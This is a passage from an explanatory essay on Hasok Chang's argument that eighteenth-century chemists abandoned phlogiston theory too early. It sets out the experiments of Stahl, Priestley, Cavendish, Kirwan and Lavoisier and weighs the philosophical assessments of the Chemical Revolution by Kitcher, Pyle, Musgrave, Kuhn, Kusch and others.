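# Hasok Chang on Phlogiston and the Recovery of Prematurely Abandoned Scientific Ideas

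## What was phlogiston, and what theory replaced it?

Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, argues that European chemists gave up phlogiston too early and that science lost knowledge as a result. Most chemists of the mid-eighteenth century believed that burning bodies and rusting metals gave off a substance, or "principle", called phlogiston. Between the 1770s and the 1790s, most of them moved towards the rival theory of the French chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier (1743–1794), who explained burning and rusting with a gas he named oxygen. Historians call this shift the Chemical Revolution and have often treated it as a clear victory for Lavoisier's theory. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, finds it hard to say which theory fitted the known facts better.

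### How phlogiston worked

The word "phlogiston" comes from the Greek for "combustible". The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) gave the idea its influential form. Like many chemists before him, Stahl supposed that a few principles underlie ordinary substances and give them their properties. According to *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017), his principles were water and three kinds of earth. Phlogiston was the inflammable earth, and any substance that contained it could burn. Chemists could not isolate phlogiston but inferred its existence from its apparent movement from one substance to another.

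On this view, a burning material releases phlogiston, and its escape produces the heat and light. Metals were thought to lose phlogiston too, but more slowly. When lead or tin is roasted in air, it turns into a dull powder, or calx. Chemists called this process calcination. Stahl thought a metal was a calx combined with phlogiston, so roasting drove off the phlogiston and left the calx.

The best evidence came from reversing the process. Heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal (this is called reduction). Charcoal burns almost completely away, so Stahl took it for nearly pure phlogiston and concluded that its phlogiston passes into the calx. He also noted that molten tin in the workshop forms a skin of ash, and that stirring in a little oil, pitch or tallow turns the ash back into tin. In his most celebrated experiment, he mixed vitriolic acid, which does not burn, with powdered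 charcoal and obtained sulphur, which burns readily. Something inflammable seemed to have passed from the charcoal into the acid.

A flame in a closed vessel soon goes out, even with fuel left. Stahl thought this happened because air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and burning stops once the air is saturated. The open atmosphere never becomes saturated, he thought, because plants removed phlogiston from it.

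Phlogiston theory thus explained fire, rust and smelting by the transfer of a single ingredient. Modern chemists also explain them by a transfer, but of oxygen, which moves in the opposite direction. A burning body takes in oxygen, and charcoal reduces a calx to metal by removing oxygen from it.

The chemists of the period had their own names for gases, which they called "airs", and for much else:

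| Old term | Modern term |
|---|---|
| Phlogiston | No equivalent |
| Calx | Metal oxide |
| Mercurius calcinatus, red precipitate | Mercuric oxide |
| Minium, red lead | An oxide of lead |
| Dephlogisticated air, pure air, vital air, fire air | Oxygen |
| Inflammable air | Hydrogen (at times carbon monoxide or a mixture) |
| Phlogisticated air | Nitrogen, for the most part |
| Fixed air | Carbon dioxide |
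| Nitrous air | Nitric oxide |
| Vitriolic acid | Sulphuric acid |
| Nitrous acid, acid of nitre | Nitric acid |
| Marine or muriatic acid | Hydrochloric acid |
| Caloric, matter of fire | No equivalent; heat is a form of energy |

### The weight of a calx

A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, as chemists had known of some metals long before Stahl. This is hard to explain if the metal has lost something. Robert Boyle had suggested in the seventeenth century that particles of fire pass through the glass vessel and lodge in the calx. Stahl rejected that and offered several other explanations. One was that a calx is denser than its metal, although Boyle had known that it is less dense. In 1764 a French chemist, Chardenon, proposed that phlogiston has a natural lightness and buoys up whatever contains it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravitation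 would oppose him.

In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that the weight gain was general, whereas before then people could treat it as a peculiarity of certain metals. Guyton still accepted phlogiston, and suggested that it makes metals lighter because it is lighter than air.

Lavoisier heard of Guyton's result early in 1772 and began his own experiments, which Kusch (2015) recounts in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*. He used a burning glass to heat phosphorus and sulphur under an inverted jar standing in water. Both gained weight, and the volume of air in the jar shrank. Lavoisier deposited three sealed notes with the French Academy of Sciences. In the first, he claimed only that burning phosphorus absorbs air. In the second, he added that it also releases phlogiston. In the third, he suggested that the air alone might explain the whole result, without phlogiston.

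For a time Lavoisier still accepted phlogiston. He supposed that a calx contains a "matter of air", which charcoal draws out by giving it phlogiston, so that the two leave together as a gas. This explained why the metal weighs less than its calx. He also had no clear idea yet which air a metal absorbs.

### A new air from mercury

The answer came from the red calx of mercury, which turns back into metal when heated, without the charcoal that most calxes need. On 1 August 1774 Joseph Priestley, an English minister and the most prolific discoverer of new gases of his day, put some of it in a glass vessel full of mercury, inverted the vessel in a basin of mercury, and focused sunlight on the calx with a lens. A gas came off readily, three or four times the bulk of the calx. Water did not absorb it, though it would have absorbed fixed air. A candle burned in the gas "with a remarkably vigorous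 flame", which Priestley wrote surprised him more than he could well express.

Priestley tested the goodness of air by mixing a sample with nitrous air and measuring how far the volume shrank. By that measure, the new gas was four or five times as good as common air. Reasoning from Stahl's theory, he concluded that a gas in which things burn so well must have a great deal of room for phlogiston, and so must contain very little to begin with. He named it dephlogisticated air. Blumenthal and Ladyman see a gap in this reasoning, because the vessel had held no ordinary air from which the calx could have removed phlogiston.

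Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish pharmacist, had isolated the same gas by 1772 but did not publish until 1777. He called it fire air. When he burned inflammable air in common air over water, a fifth of the air vanished and he could find no product. He concluded that fire air and phlogiston had combined to form heat, which had escaped through the glass.

Lavoisier repeated the mercury experiment. When he read *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals* to the Academy in April 1775, he did not yet distinguish the gas he had released from the calx from common air. By the time he published the paper in 1778, he took the gas to be one component of common air, a correction he perhaps owed to Priestley's work. He now held that metals combine with this component alone, and that the calx is heavier than the metal by exactly the weight of the gas absorbed.

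### Inflammable air and water

Inflammable air was a promising new candidate for phlogiston. In 1766 the English experimenter Henry Cavendish collected this gas, which metals give off in dilute acid, and found it between seven and eleven times lighter than common air. He thought it was the metal's own phlogiston, released unchanged. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan adopted this view in the early 1780s. If it was right, phlogiston was a gas that could be collected in a jar, and adding it to a calx should produce metal.

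In *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), Priestley admitted that he had been half inclined to adopt Lavoisier's view. He heated minium to drive out any air it held, put it on a piece of broken crucible in a receiver of inflammable air over water, and heated it again with a twelve-inch burning lens. The powder turned black and melted together as lead, and the water rose inside the receiver. In a more careful trial, 101 ounce measures of inflammable air shrank to two, and the remainder was still inflammable. Alkaline air (ammonia) worked equally well, but fixed air, nitrous air, common air and several others produced no metal. Priestley also recovered tin, bismuth and silver from their calxes, and calculated that an ounce of lead takes up about 100 ounce measures of inflammable air.

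Priestley took this as direct proof that the calx was visibly absorbing phlogiston, the name chemists already used for the substance that turned a calx into a metal. He had also tried to show that the calx gained the weight of the gas, but failed because the heat always drove off some of the calx as smoke.

Cavendish had meanwhile done experiments that would change how this result was interpreted. He did most of them in the summer of 1781 and described them in *Experiments on Air* (1784). Priestley had reported a trial by the lecturer John Warltire, who fired a mixture of common and inflammable air with an electric spark and noticed both a loss of weight and a dew on the glass. Cavendish repeated it several times. He usually found no loss of weight, and never more than a fifth of a grain, but the dew did form. When he fired the gases in the right proportion, almost all the inflammable air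 and about a fifth of the common air disappeared. To get enough dew to examine, he burned a large volume of the two gases at the mouth of a glass tube eight feet long and collected 135 grains of liquid, about nine grams. The liquid was water. It had no taste or smell and left nothing behind when he boiled it away.

When Cavendish replaced common air with dephlogisticated air, roughly two volumes of inflammable air to one of dephlogisticated air gave the same result, except that the water was sometimes slightly acid. He traced the acid to an impurity. When he deliberately added phlogisticated air to the mixture, the liquid was about three times as acid.

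Lavoisier heard of this in the summer of 1783, when Cavendish's assistant Charles Blagden visited Paris. Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace burned the two gases together in a closed apparatus over mercury, and obtained pure water weighing nearly as much as the gases had. The *Report of a memoir read by M. Lavoisier at the public session* (1783) describes how Lavoisier then tried to decompose water by leaving it with clean iron filings over mercury. The iron rusted and gained weight, and inflammable air collected above it. He concluded that water, which chemists had always counted as an element, is a compound of the two gases.

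This gave him a new explanation for Priestley's lead. The calx gives up its own oxygen rather than absorbing the inflammable air, and the oxygen combines with that air to make water. Priestley had missed it because he was working over a trough of water. Chang notes that the water appeared when Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury.

In 1785 Lavoisier staged a large public demonstration. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel packed with iron filings and collected inflammable air and some unchanged water. If iron takes oxygen from steam and releases the inflammable air, the weight gained by the barrel plus the weight of the gas should equal the weight of the water consumed. Lavoisier announced that it did, and that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pound of oxygen and 0.13133727 pound of hydrogen. (The modern figures are about 0.89 and 0.11.) Kusch reports that many of those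 present were convinced, but that many supporters of phlogiston doubted both the precision of the figures to eight decimal places and Lavoisier's interpretation.

### Lavoisier's theory

Lavoisier had set out the core of his theory in "Memoir on Combustion in General", which he read to the Academy in September 1777 (reprinted with notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*). He began with four regularities. Every combustion releases heat or light. Bodies burn only in pure air, his name then for Priestley's gas. The burning body gains weight in proportion to the air it uses up. The product is an acid, such as vitriolic acid from sulphur or phosphoric acid from phosphorus. Metals follow the same rules, except that they form a calx instead of an acid.

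Weight accounts for only part of this list. Lavoisier also had to explain where the fire comes from. He proposed that a second invisible substance, a subtle, elastic fluid he called the matter of fire and later caloric, pervades all bodies. In his theory, a solid melts when it takes up enough caloric, and a liquid becomes a gas when it takes up more. Every gas is therefore a compound of some "base" with a large quantity of caloric.

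In Lavoisier's theory, pure air consists of the oxygen base dissolved in caloric. When phosphorus burns, it attracts the base more strongly than caloric does, so the base leaves the gas and joins the phosphorus, which becomes an acid and gains weight. The freed caloric escapes as flame and heat. Charcoal gives out less heat than phosphorus, Lavoisier thought, because its product is a gas and retains part of the caloric. When a metal is roasted, the exchange is so slow that nobody notices the heat. Breathing is a similar process, in which the air decomposed in the lungs keeps an animal warm.

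Stahl thought the source of fire was in the fuel, while Lavoisier placed it in the air, and even called pure air "the true combustible body and perhaps the only one in nature". Lavoisier also complained that Stahl's followers argued in a circle, because they explained burning by the presence of phlogiston and inferred the presence of phlogiston from burning. He offered his own view in 1777 as a hypothesis, more probable than Stahl's but not rigorously demonstrated.

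Lavoisier's doctrine of acids came from the fourth regularity. Sulphur, phosphorus and charcoal all yield acids when burned, so the substance they absorb might be what makes acids acidic. Lavoisier came to believe this of all acids, and coined the word oxygen from the Greek for "acid-former". Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, contains no oxygen, and no one could extract any from it. Lavoisier expected that better methods would succeed, and his list of elements included a "muriatic radical", which was what would remain once the oxygen was removed.

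Lavoisier published his finished system in *The Elements of Chemistry* in 1789, two years after he and three allies had published a reformed set of chemical names. The first chapter is about caloric, and the book reaches oxygen and the acids some chapters later. Lavoisier defined an element as any substance that chemists have not yet managed to break down. His table of simple substances lists light and caloric first, above oxygen.

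### Three ways to keep phlogiston

By the 1780s, chemists who still believed in phlogiston disagreed about what it was. Lavoisier exploited this disagreement in an essay, translated by Best (2015) in *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I*, where he accused his French colleagues of replacing Stahl's theory with several incompatible ones. Three chemists in Britain and Ireland developed versions of the theory that took the new experiments into account. All three came to accept that a calx takes up something from the air, which resolves the old puzzle about weight. They disagreed about what that something is and what happens when the two gases explode and leave water.

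In 1784 Cavendish dropped the idea that inflammable air is pure phlogiston because of how the gases reacted, not because of their weight. Dephlogisticated air takes phlogiston from nitrous air without heating, but it does not react with inflammable air until the mixture is red-hot. He thought it would be strange if a gas could remove phlogiston from another substance but not combine with free phlogiston. He therefore took inflammable air to be water with phlogiston added, and dephlogisticated air to be water with phlogiston removed. On this view, when the two gases explode together, phlogiston passes from the inflammable air to the dephlogisticated air, leaving both as plain water, and no new substance is made.

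Symbols that Cavendish did not use make the scheme easier to follow. Write W for water and φ for phlogiston. Inflammable air is W + φ, dephlogisticated air is W − φ, and together they make 2W. Now let a metal M absorb dephlogisticated air:

M + (W − φ) = (M − φ) + W

The left side describes a calx as Lavoisier did, as a metal joined to the gas, and the right side describes it as a metal that has lost its phlogiston and gained water. Cavendish saw that the two descriptions were equivalent and that experiments could hardly distinguish them, because he knew of no way to move phlogiston between bodies that ruled out water moving too. He fairly summarized how Lavoisier would explain each of his results, but kept phlogiston because it "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's". He also gave some weight to an argument about plants, which feed on water and a few airs and turn back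 into these when burned. If plants also contain phlogiston, they are more complex than what they feed on, and he found it more natural to look for nature's great variety in the more complex bodies. According to Kirwan's report to Guyton early in 1787, Cavendish had by then renounced phlogiston.

Priestley changed his theory more often. Soon after the lead experiment he stopped equating phlogiston with inflammable air and adopted Cavendish's view of that gas. From 1788 he departed from Cavendish on dephlogisticated air, which he took to be water joined to a "principle of acidity". He said that in the explosion phlogiston and this principle unite to form nitrous acid, releasing water that both gases had already contained. Cavendish had attributed the acid to an impurity, but Priestley considered it the true product. When he found water with no acid in it, he suggested that the acid had escaped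 because it is so volatile. He never settled on what calxes contained, and at different times found fixed air, dephlogisticated air and water in them. He defended phlogiston for the rest of his life.

Kirwan's theory was the most fully developed of the three and the most clearly testable. Unlike the others, he still identified phlogiston with inflammable air, and he held that every metal and every combustible body contains it. In his account, when a metal calcines, its phlogiston combines with dephlogisticated air to form fixed air, which the calx absorbs, becoming heavier. Cavendish's production of water from the same two airs was an obvious obstacle. Kirwan replied that they form water at high temperatures and fixed air at lower ones. This even let him accept Lavoisier's weights from the gun-barrel experiment.

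The argument now depended on whether such processes produced fixed air. Kirwan wrote in 1784 that he had assumed they did because of Priestley's many experiments. Priestley had heated iron filings with red precipitate and collected a great deal of fixed air, although the materials separately gave him only inflammable and dephlogisticated air. But Cavendish had washed his gases with lime water, which fixed air turns cloudy, and then exploded them over more lime water, which stayed clear. Lavoisier had shown that fixed air forms when charcoal combines with pure air, so a trace of carbon in the materials could account for Priestley's result.

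Kirwan defended his position at length in *An Essay on Phlogiston and the Constitution of Acids* (1787). Within a year Marie-Anne Lavoisier had translated it into French, and her husband Antoine published the translation with replies to each chapter by himself and his allies. One of these allies was Guyton, who had changed sides. He objected that Kirwan had never shown that sulphur, phosphorus, charcoal or the metals contained inflammable air, and had only argued by analogy that they must.

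In 1791 Kirwan announced that he was abandoning phlogiston in two letters, one to the French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet and one to Lorenz Crell in Germany. His main reason, as Kusch quotes him, was that he knew of "no clear and decisive experiment" to show that fixed air forms from dephlogisticated air and phlogiston. Without such an experiment, he could not show that metals contain inflammable air.

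## Did chemists have decisive reasons to drop phlogiston?

Kirwan gave up phlogiston because he could not find an experiment that his own theory needed. Several philosophers of science have argued that other chemists had equally good reasons, and that by the late 1780s any reasonable chemist had to side with Lavoisier on the evidence. Chang disagrees, and his wider argument depends on his being right about this, because chemists can hardly have dropped phlogiston too early if the evidence had already settled the dispute.

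Three of these philosophers, Philip Kitcher, Andrew Pyle and Alan Musgrave, accept that Lavoisier's theory had little overall advantage before about 1783, when he learned that inflammable air and dephlogisticated air burn to form water. Kitcher attributes its later advantage to weights, Pyle to simplicity and Musgrave to successful predictions. Lavoisier's conduct fits the 1783 date. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, he became more aggressive only after the news about water let him complete his theory, and French chemists came to a general sense of crisis over phlogiston after he attacked it in 1785.

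### Could phlogiston theory account for the weights?

Kitcher, in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), starts from the weight that a body gains when it burns or calcines. He says the supporters of phlogiston responded to this reasonably rather than ignoring it. They accepted that the body absorbs part of the air, and tried to combine this with the old idea that it gives off phlogiston. But the compromise failed. Kitcher's main example is Kirwan, whose claims about fixed air became convoluted and failed experimental tests. Kitcher thinks the other phlogiston theories did no better.

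Chang accepts the verdict on Kirwan but does not think it applies to everyone else. Kitcher discusses Cavendish's 1766 theory, in which inflammable air was phlogiston, but leaves out his 1784 theory, in which inflammable air was water with phlogiston added. The later theory did not require fixed air, and Chang finds no contradiction in it.

Priestley's reduction of lead calx in inflammable air shows how well Cavendish's theory could account for weights. In modern relative weights, which nobody had in the 1780s, 223 parts of the simplest lead oxide (Priestley's minium contains a little more oxygen) and 2 parts of inflammable air give 207 parts of lead and 18 parts of water.

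In Lavoisier's terms, the calx consists of 207 parts of lead and 16 of oxygen. The oxygen leaves the lead and joins the 2 parts of hydrogen to make water.

Now suppose, with Cavendish, that both starting materials already contain water, and that phlogiston weighs nothing. The calx consists of 207 parts of lead without its phlogiston and 16 parts of water. The inflammable air is 2 parts of water plus phlogiston. When Priestley heats them, the phlogiston passes to the lead and turns it into shining metal, which still weighs 207. The water from the calx and the gas remains, weighing 18 in total.

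| Substance | In Lavoisier's terms | In Cavendish's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lead calx (223) | Lead 207 + oxygen 16 | Lead without phlogiston 207 + water 16 |
| Inflammable air (2) | Hydrogen 2 | Water 2 + phlogiston 0 |
| **Total before** | **225** | **225** |
| Lead (207) | Lead 207 | Lead without phlogiston 207 + phlogiston 0 |
| Water (18) | Oxygen 16 + hydrogen 2 | Water 16 + water 2 |
| **Total after** | **225** | **225** |

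Both accounts give the right weight for every substance. Cavendish's scheme only replaces Lavoisier's oxygen with "water minus phlogiston" and his hydrogen with "water plus phlogiston", and if phlogiston weighs nothing, this changes none of the weights. So chemists could not have decided between the two accounts of this reaction by weighing, however accurate their balances.

The sum gives phlogiston no positive support either, since adding a weightless ingredient doesn't change the total. The 16 parts of water in the calx are also an assumption, copied from Lavoisier's figure for oxygen. Cavendish had not shown that either gas contains water. According to Blumenthal and Ladyman, Kirwan objected that drying inflammable air, however thoroughly, doesn't change its properties. They add that inflammable air is thousands of times lighter than water, so phlogiston would need an enormous power to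 make water light. But Lavoisier gave caloric a similar power when he used it to explain how a liquid becomes a gas.

### What Lavoisier's theory got wrong

Kitcher admits that Lavoisier had difficulties with heat and acids, but gives no details. Chang objects that this comparison is lopsided. Both sides were wrong about a good deal, so a chemist had to ask which side was wrong about more. Chang sets out Lavoisier's failures at length.

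Lavoisier held that every acid contains oxygen. Cavendish had pointed out in 1784 that no one could remove the acidity of muriatic acid or the acid of tartar by adding phlogiston, which he considered equivalent to extracting oxygen. Lavoisier was equally confident that fluoric and boracic acid contained oxygen, and he listed a radical for each among his elements. Boracic acid does contain oxygen, but prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide) and sulphuretted hydrogen (hydrogen sulphide) do not, and his followers found no way to turn these exceptions into new discoveries.

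Lavoisier's account of fire had more trouble. It held that the heat of a fire is caloric released when oxygen gas condenses into a solid or liquid. If so, nothing should burn without oxygen gas, and a gas that condenses should give off heat. But gunpowder burns very well without air. Its oxygen comes from solid saltpetre, and on Lavoisier's theory oxygen in a solid has already lost the caloric that made it a gas. Berthollet raised this problem before he became one of Lavoisier's closest allies, and Lavoisier, whose laboratory was in the Paris Arsenal, must have seen that it was serious. Lavoisier had an answer for charcoal, which gives off heat although its product is a gas, but some gases combined and condensed with hardly any heat. Thomas Thomson listed such difficulties in a widely used chemistry textbook in 1802.

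A further exception was the yellow-green gas now called chlorine, which Scheele had made in 1774 from muriatic acid and the mineral pyrolusite. Lavoisier had claimed that bodies burn only in oxygen, but the German chemist Johann Friedrich Westrumb showed in 1790 that many substances burn in chlorine, according to Blumenthal and Ladyman's *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* (2018). Lavoisier's allies took chlorine to be a compound of muriatic acid and oxygen, which would have made the exception less serious, but chlorine is an element.

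Chang adds many smaller observations that Lavoisier's side dismissed. When Priestley passed nitrous vapour into distilled water, for example, the water grew warm, sparkled with escaping air and turned blue, then green. Chang says chemists could not weigh all this against phlogiston's failures because they had no agreed way to combine a theory's successes and failures into a single score.

A score might not have helped much, because the failures are of different kinds. Gunpowder refutes Lavoisier's account of where the heat comes from, but not his claim that burning bodies combine with oxygen, since the saltpetre supplies the oxygen. Likewise, acids without oxygen refute his theory of acids, but not his account of what a calx contains. Chang answers that the doctrines about heat and acids were not incidental, because Lavoisier named oxygen after its supposed power to make acids and opened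 his textbook with caloric. This shows that the doctrines mattered to Lavoisier, but not that his account of metals and gases depended on them, and later chemists kept that account without them. Supporters of phlogiston could ask for the same leniency, but it is hard to see what would remain of Kirwan's theory without the claim that metals contain inflammable air.

### Was oxygen the simpler theory?

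Pyle, in "The Rationality of the Chemical Revolution" (2000), argues that after 1783 phlogiston's supporters had to give a needlessly complicated account, in which a metal loses phlogiston and also takes in something else. By his count, they needed four factors to explain combustion, while Lavoisier needed three. He does not think the weight of a calx refuted phlogiston outright.

Chang disputes the count. It presumably gives Lavoisier's theory three factors (the fuel, the oxygen base and caloric) and the phlogiston theory a fourth, phlogiston. But some chemists used phlogiston to explain the heat and so did not need caloric, while Lavoisier also had a separate substance for light. Counted this way, their theory has three substances and Lavoisier's has four. Chang also doubts that anyone should choose the basic theory of chemistry because it has one substance fewer.

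Pyle also repeats Lavoisier's complaint that no two supporters of phlogiston could agree on what it was. Chang says this disagreement gave no individual chemist a reason to change his mind, just as a Christian need not give up Christianity because its branches contradict one another. Lavoisier's followers disagreed too, for example over whether light was distinct from caloric and whether caloric consisted of particles.

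These replies address the counting, but a better version of Pyle's argument doesn't rely on it. Stahl inferred phlogiston because something seemed to pass between charcoal and calx. Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that once chemists could collect and weigh the air that a metal absorbs, they knew what was passing and no longer had the main evidence for phlogiston. The later theories also gave up the most natural use of phlogiston, which was to explain what escapes as flame. Cavendish and Kirwan instead kept it inside the calx, joined to what the metal had absorbed.

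### Which side made successful predictions?

Chang considers Musgrave's "Why did oxygen supplant phlogiston?" (1976) the best philosophical treatment of the episode. Musgrave applies the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that scientists work within research programmes, which are families of theories that share a core. A programme is progressive as long as it predicts new facts. It is degenerating if its supporters merely adjust it to facts that others have found, and Lakatos held that it is irrational to stay with a degenerating programme when a progressive rival is available.

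On Musgrave's account, the phlogiston programme was progressive until 1783, and its last success was Priestley's prediction that inflammable air would reduce lead calx. Musgrave credits Lavoisier with then predicting that this experiment would produce water. After that, Musgrave says, the supporters of phlogiston kept changing their theories to fit awkward results and predicted nothing new.

Chang finds that Lavoisier's side predicted very little after 1783. Lavoisier worked out only after Priestley's experiment that water must have formed in the vessel. Cavendish's theory also implied that water would form, and Cavendish probably prompted Priestley to repeat the experiment over mercury, where the water appeared. Even the claim that water is a compound began as a repair to Lavoisier's theory. His doctrine of acids implied that inflammable air should burn to form an acid, but when he looked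 for that acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82, he found neither acid nor water.

In Musgrave's other example, iron filings rusted in water and released inflammable air, as Lavoisier had expected. Chang replies that Cavendish could have expected this too. In Cavendish's theory, the iron gives its phlogiston to the water, and inflammable air is water combined with phlogiston. The same reasoning explains the gun-barrel experiment. Lavoisier also confidently predicted that muriatic acid would yield oxygen, but that prediction kept failing.

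This reply shows that chemists could not use the experiments to choose between Lavoisier's theory and Cavendish's. It is less effective against Musgrave, who wants to know which programme was leading chemists to new facts. Lavoisier reported his result with the iron filings in 1783, and Cavendish published his new theory in 1784. Deriving a result after a rival has announced it deserves less credit than announcing it first. Still, one such success is weak evidence that a whole programme was progressive. Blumenthal and Ladyman make the broader claim that the new system of composition predicted new compounds on an unprecedented scale after 1787, and could give each newly discovered substance a place at once. They cite the naturalist Georges Cuvier, who gave chemistry twice as much space as any other science in his 1810 report on the natural sciences. A chemist choosing sides in 1790 could have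 hoped for that growth but had not yet seen most of it.

### Did the two sides want different things?

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought the two sides handled different problems well and judged theories by different standards. He found no point at which holding out for phlogiston became illogical. Chang takes this further in his book *Is Water H2O?* (2012). As Kusch summarises it, both sides wanted to explain combustion, calcination and reduction. But phlogiston's supporters also cared about the weather, which hardly concerned Lavoisier's side, while Lavoisier's side cared about the chemistry of salts. Each side tended to do well on the problems it thought important.

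The two sides also valued different qualities in a theory. In Chang's account, Lavoisier's side favoured simplicity, novelty and a single system for everyone, while their opponents favoured completeness, respect for established ideas and a variety of approaches. Lavoisier had nothing to say about Priestley's green water, which might have troubled a chemist who valued completeness but not one who valued simplicity. Chang sees no neutral way to rank the two sets of values, and concludes that chemistry should have kept both systems.

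The evidence for such a neat division is mixed. Blumenthal and Ladyman quote Priestley invoking Newton's rule against multiplying causes unnecessarily and warning against incoherent systems. If the leading defender of phlogiston wanted simplicity and consistency, critics could fairly judge his theory by those standards. Klein (2015) doubts that the two sides formed separate traditions at all, and argues that chemists could easily move from one system to the other. She adds that Lavoisier's system made chemistry easier to teach and discuss, which chemists on both sides wanted.

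In *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, Jacoby argues that the two sides also shared a method, since chemists had trusted the balance long before Lavoisier used it with greater precision. Kirwan and Priestley both answered the gun-barrel experiment in detail. They read the evidence differently from Lavoisier, but they shared a practice with him and could argue with him. Jacoby thinks that Lavoisier's handling of the evidence fit the norms everyone accepted better, which gave chemists objective reasons to prefer oxygen. In *Acids and Rust*, Jacoby (2021) applies the same approach to the experiments on acids and again concludes that chemists could resolve their disagreement rationally.

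Chemists' shared trust in weighing counts against theories that get the weights wrong, but Cavendish's account of the lead experiment gets them right. If his theory was worse than Lavoisier's, it must have been for a reason other than the weights.

### The impasses of the phlogiston theories

Blumenthal and Ladyman find the fault in Cavendish's treatment of acids. In 1785 he passed electric sparks through a mixture of dephlogisticated and phlogisticated air (oxygen and nitrogen) above a caustic potash solution. In the right proportions, nearly all of both gases disappeared, and evaporating the liquid left nitre. The nitre showed that nitrous acid had formed, which happened only when both gases were present. Lavoisier's allies inferred that the acid contains both gases. Cavendish explained the acid as phlogisticated air that has lost its phlogiston.

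In this paper Cavendish acknowledged that he was using dephlogisticated air in two ways. Sometimes adding it to a body meant removing phlogiston and adding water, and sometimes it meant only removing phlogiston. He thought that the difference affected only how dilute the acid would be. Blumenthal and Ladyman work through his papers and find four different rules:

| Change | What adding phlogiston amounts to |
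|---|---|
| Calx to metal | Removing dephlogisticated air and adding water |
| Nitrous fumes to nitrous air, or nitrous air to phlogisticated air | Removing dephlogisticated air |
| Nitrous acid to phlogisticated air | Removing dephlogisticated air and water |
| Nitrous acid to nitrous fumes, in the simplest case | Removing water |

No single ingredient can follow all four rules, so the theory appears to contain several contradictions, although Chang considers it free of them. Blumenthal and Ladyman also find it strange that Cavendish, who had a very accurate balance, measured these gases by volume instead of weighing them. They say that he would have had to abandon his theories if he had weighed them.

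That last claim is probably too strong. Cavendish could have treated nitrous acid as he treated the calx, by saying that its extra weight was water hidden in the dephlogisticated air. He never applied this rule everywhere. Doing so might have removed the contradictions, but the result would have matched Lavoisier's chemistry compound by compound, with phlogiston as an extra ingredient that no one could weigh or isolate.

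The other theories also had problems. In Priestley's late theory, phlogiston and the principle of acidity passed through glass in some experiments but not in others, and he never settled whether they had weight. He could therefore explain almost any result, and no other leading supporter of phlogiston adopted the theory. Scheele still held in 1785 that inflammable air and fire air produce heat that escapes through the glass. If so, a sealed vessel should have lost weight, but it did not. The German chemist Friedrich Gren tried to save Stahl's original view by denying that solids absorb air and by attributing a natural lightness to phlogiston. He abandoned that version in 1790 because of objections from a physicist named Mayer.

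Blumenthal and Ladyman see a common difficulty behind most of these failures. A chemist who identified phlogiston with a known gas, as Kirwan did, had to find that gas in metals and could not. Priestley and Scheele avoided this by treating phlogiston as impossible to isolate, which gave other chemists little to test.

### How the theories compared in 1790

In their second article, Blumenthal and Ladyman compare the theories as they stood in 1790–91, first by subject (oxygen, other gases, calcination, water, acids and heat) and then by the standards chemists used at the time. They find that the comparison overwhelmingly favours Lavoisier. They place the turning point in 1785 and say his advantage became clearer from 1787.

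By 1790, for example, a very detailed experiment on water had confirmed Lavoisier's weights for the two gases and their product. Chemists could test his system by weighing every simple substance in it except light and caloric. Blumenthal and Ladyman grant most of the failures on Chang's list. They call Lavoisier's theory of heat clearly questionable and agree that nobody had solved the problem of acidity. But chemists had found oxygen in most of the acids they knew, and when a substance formed several acids, the one with more oxygen was more acidic. Blumenthal and Ladyman find no phlogiston theory that did as well on either heat or acidity.

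Parts of this comparison are unfair. Blumenthal and Ladyman say that Lavoisier's chemistry was far simpler and more consistent than the phlogiston theories taken together, but no one believed all those theories at once, so Chang's reply to Pyle applies here too. Their case is better when they take the theories one at a time, because each had serious faults by 1790.

Berthollet's change of mind supports them. He wrote to Guyton in May 1785 that he had defended phlogiston while Lavoisier could not explain where inflammable air came from and was mistaken about nitrous acid. The work on water had since explained the source of the air, and new experiments had corrected Lavoisier on the acid. Berthollet also knew the gunpowder objection, having raised it himself. By 1789 he was arguing that some acids probably contain no oxygen, and he suggested defining an acid by the salts it forms. So a chemist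 could know the main items on Chang's list and still have good reasons to prefer Lavoisier.

### Reasons to trust Lavoisier

Kusch grants, for the sake of argument, that experiments and theory alone did not compel anyone to drop phlogiston, but he argues that by the 1780s or 1790s most chemists had other, overwhelmingly good reasons to do so. Scientists see very little of the evidence for themselves and accept most of it on the word of others. They judge whom to believe by track record, institution and standing among colleagues, and Kusch counts these judgements as proper reasons.

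They become especially important in what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Scientists need a well-conducted experiment to find out what happens in nature, but when the result is in dispute, they may be able to judge whether an experiment was well conducted only by whether it gave the right result. More experiments cannot settle the dispute, because each side dismisses those that go against it. Priestley and Lavoisier were in this position. Priestley held that a careful chemist would always detect some fixed air when reducing a calx to metal, while Lavoisier attributed the fixed air to contaminated materials. According to Kusch, such disputes end when the community changes its mind about whom to trust.

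His main example, taken from the historian Karl Hufbauer, comes from Germany. In 1790 and 1791 several German supporters of phlogiston denied that freshly made calx of mercury gives off oxygen when heated. They said Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. A group in Berlin, among them Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt, repeated the experiment many times and found oxygen every time. By 1792 the phlogiston supporters accepted that oxygen appeared, but said it came from the action of the calx on absorbed water. They proposed that someone drive all the water out of the calx before reducing it. But if oxygen still appeared, they would conclude that some water had remained, so no result would have changed their minds.

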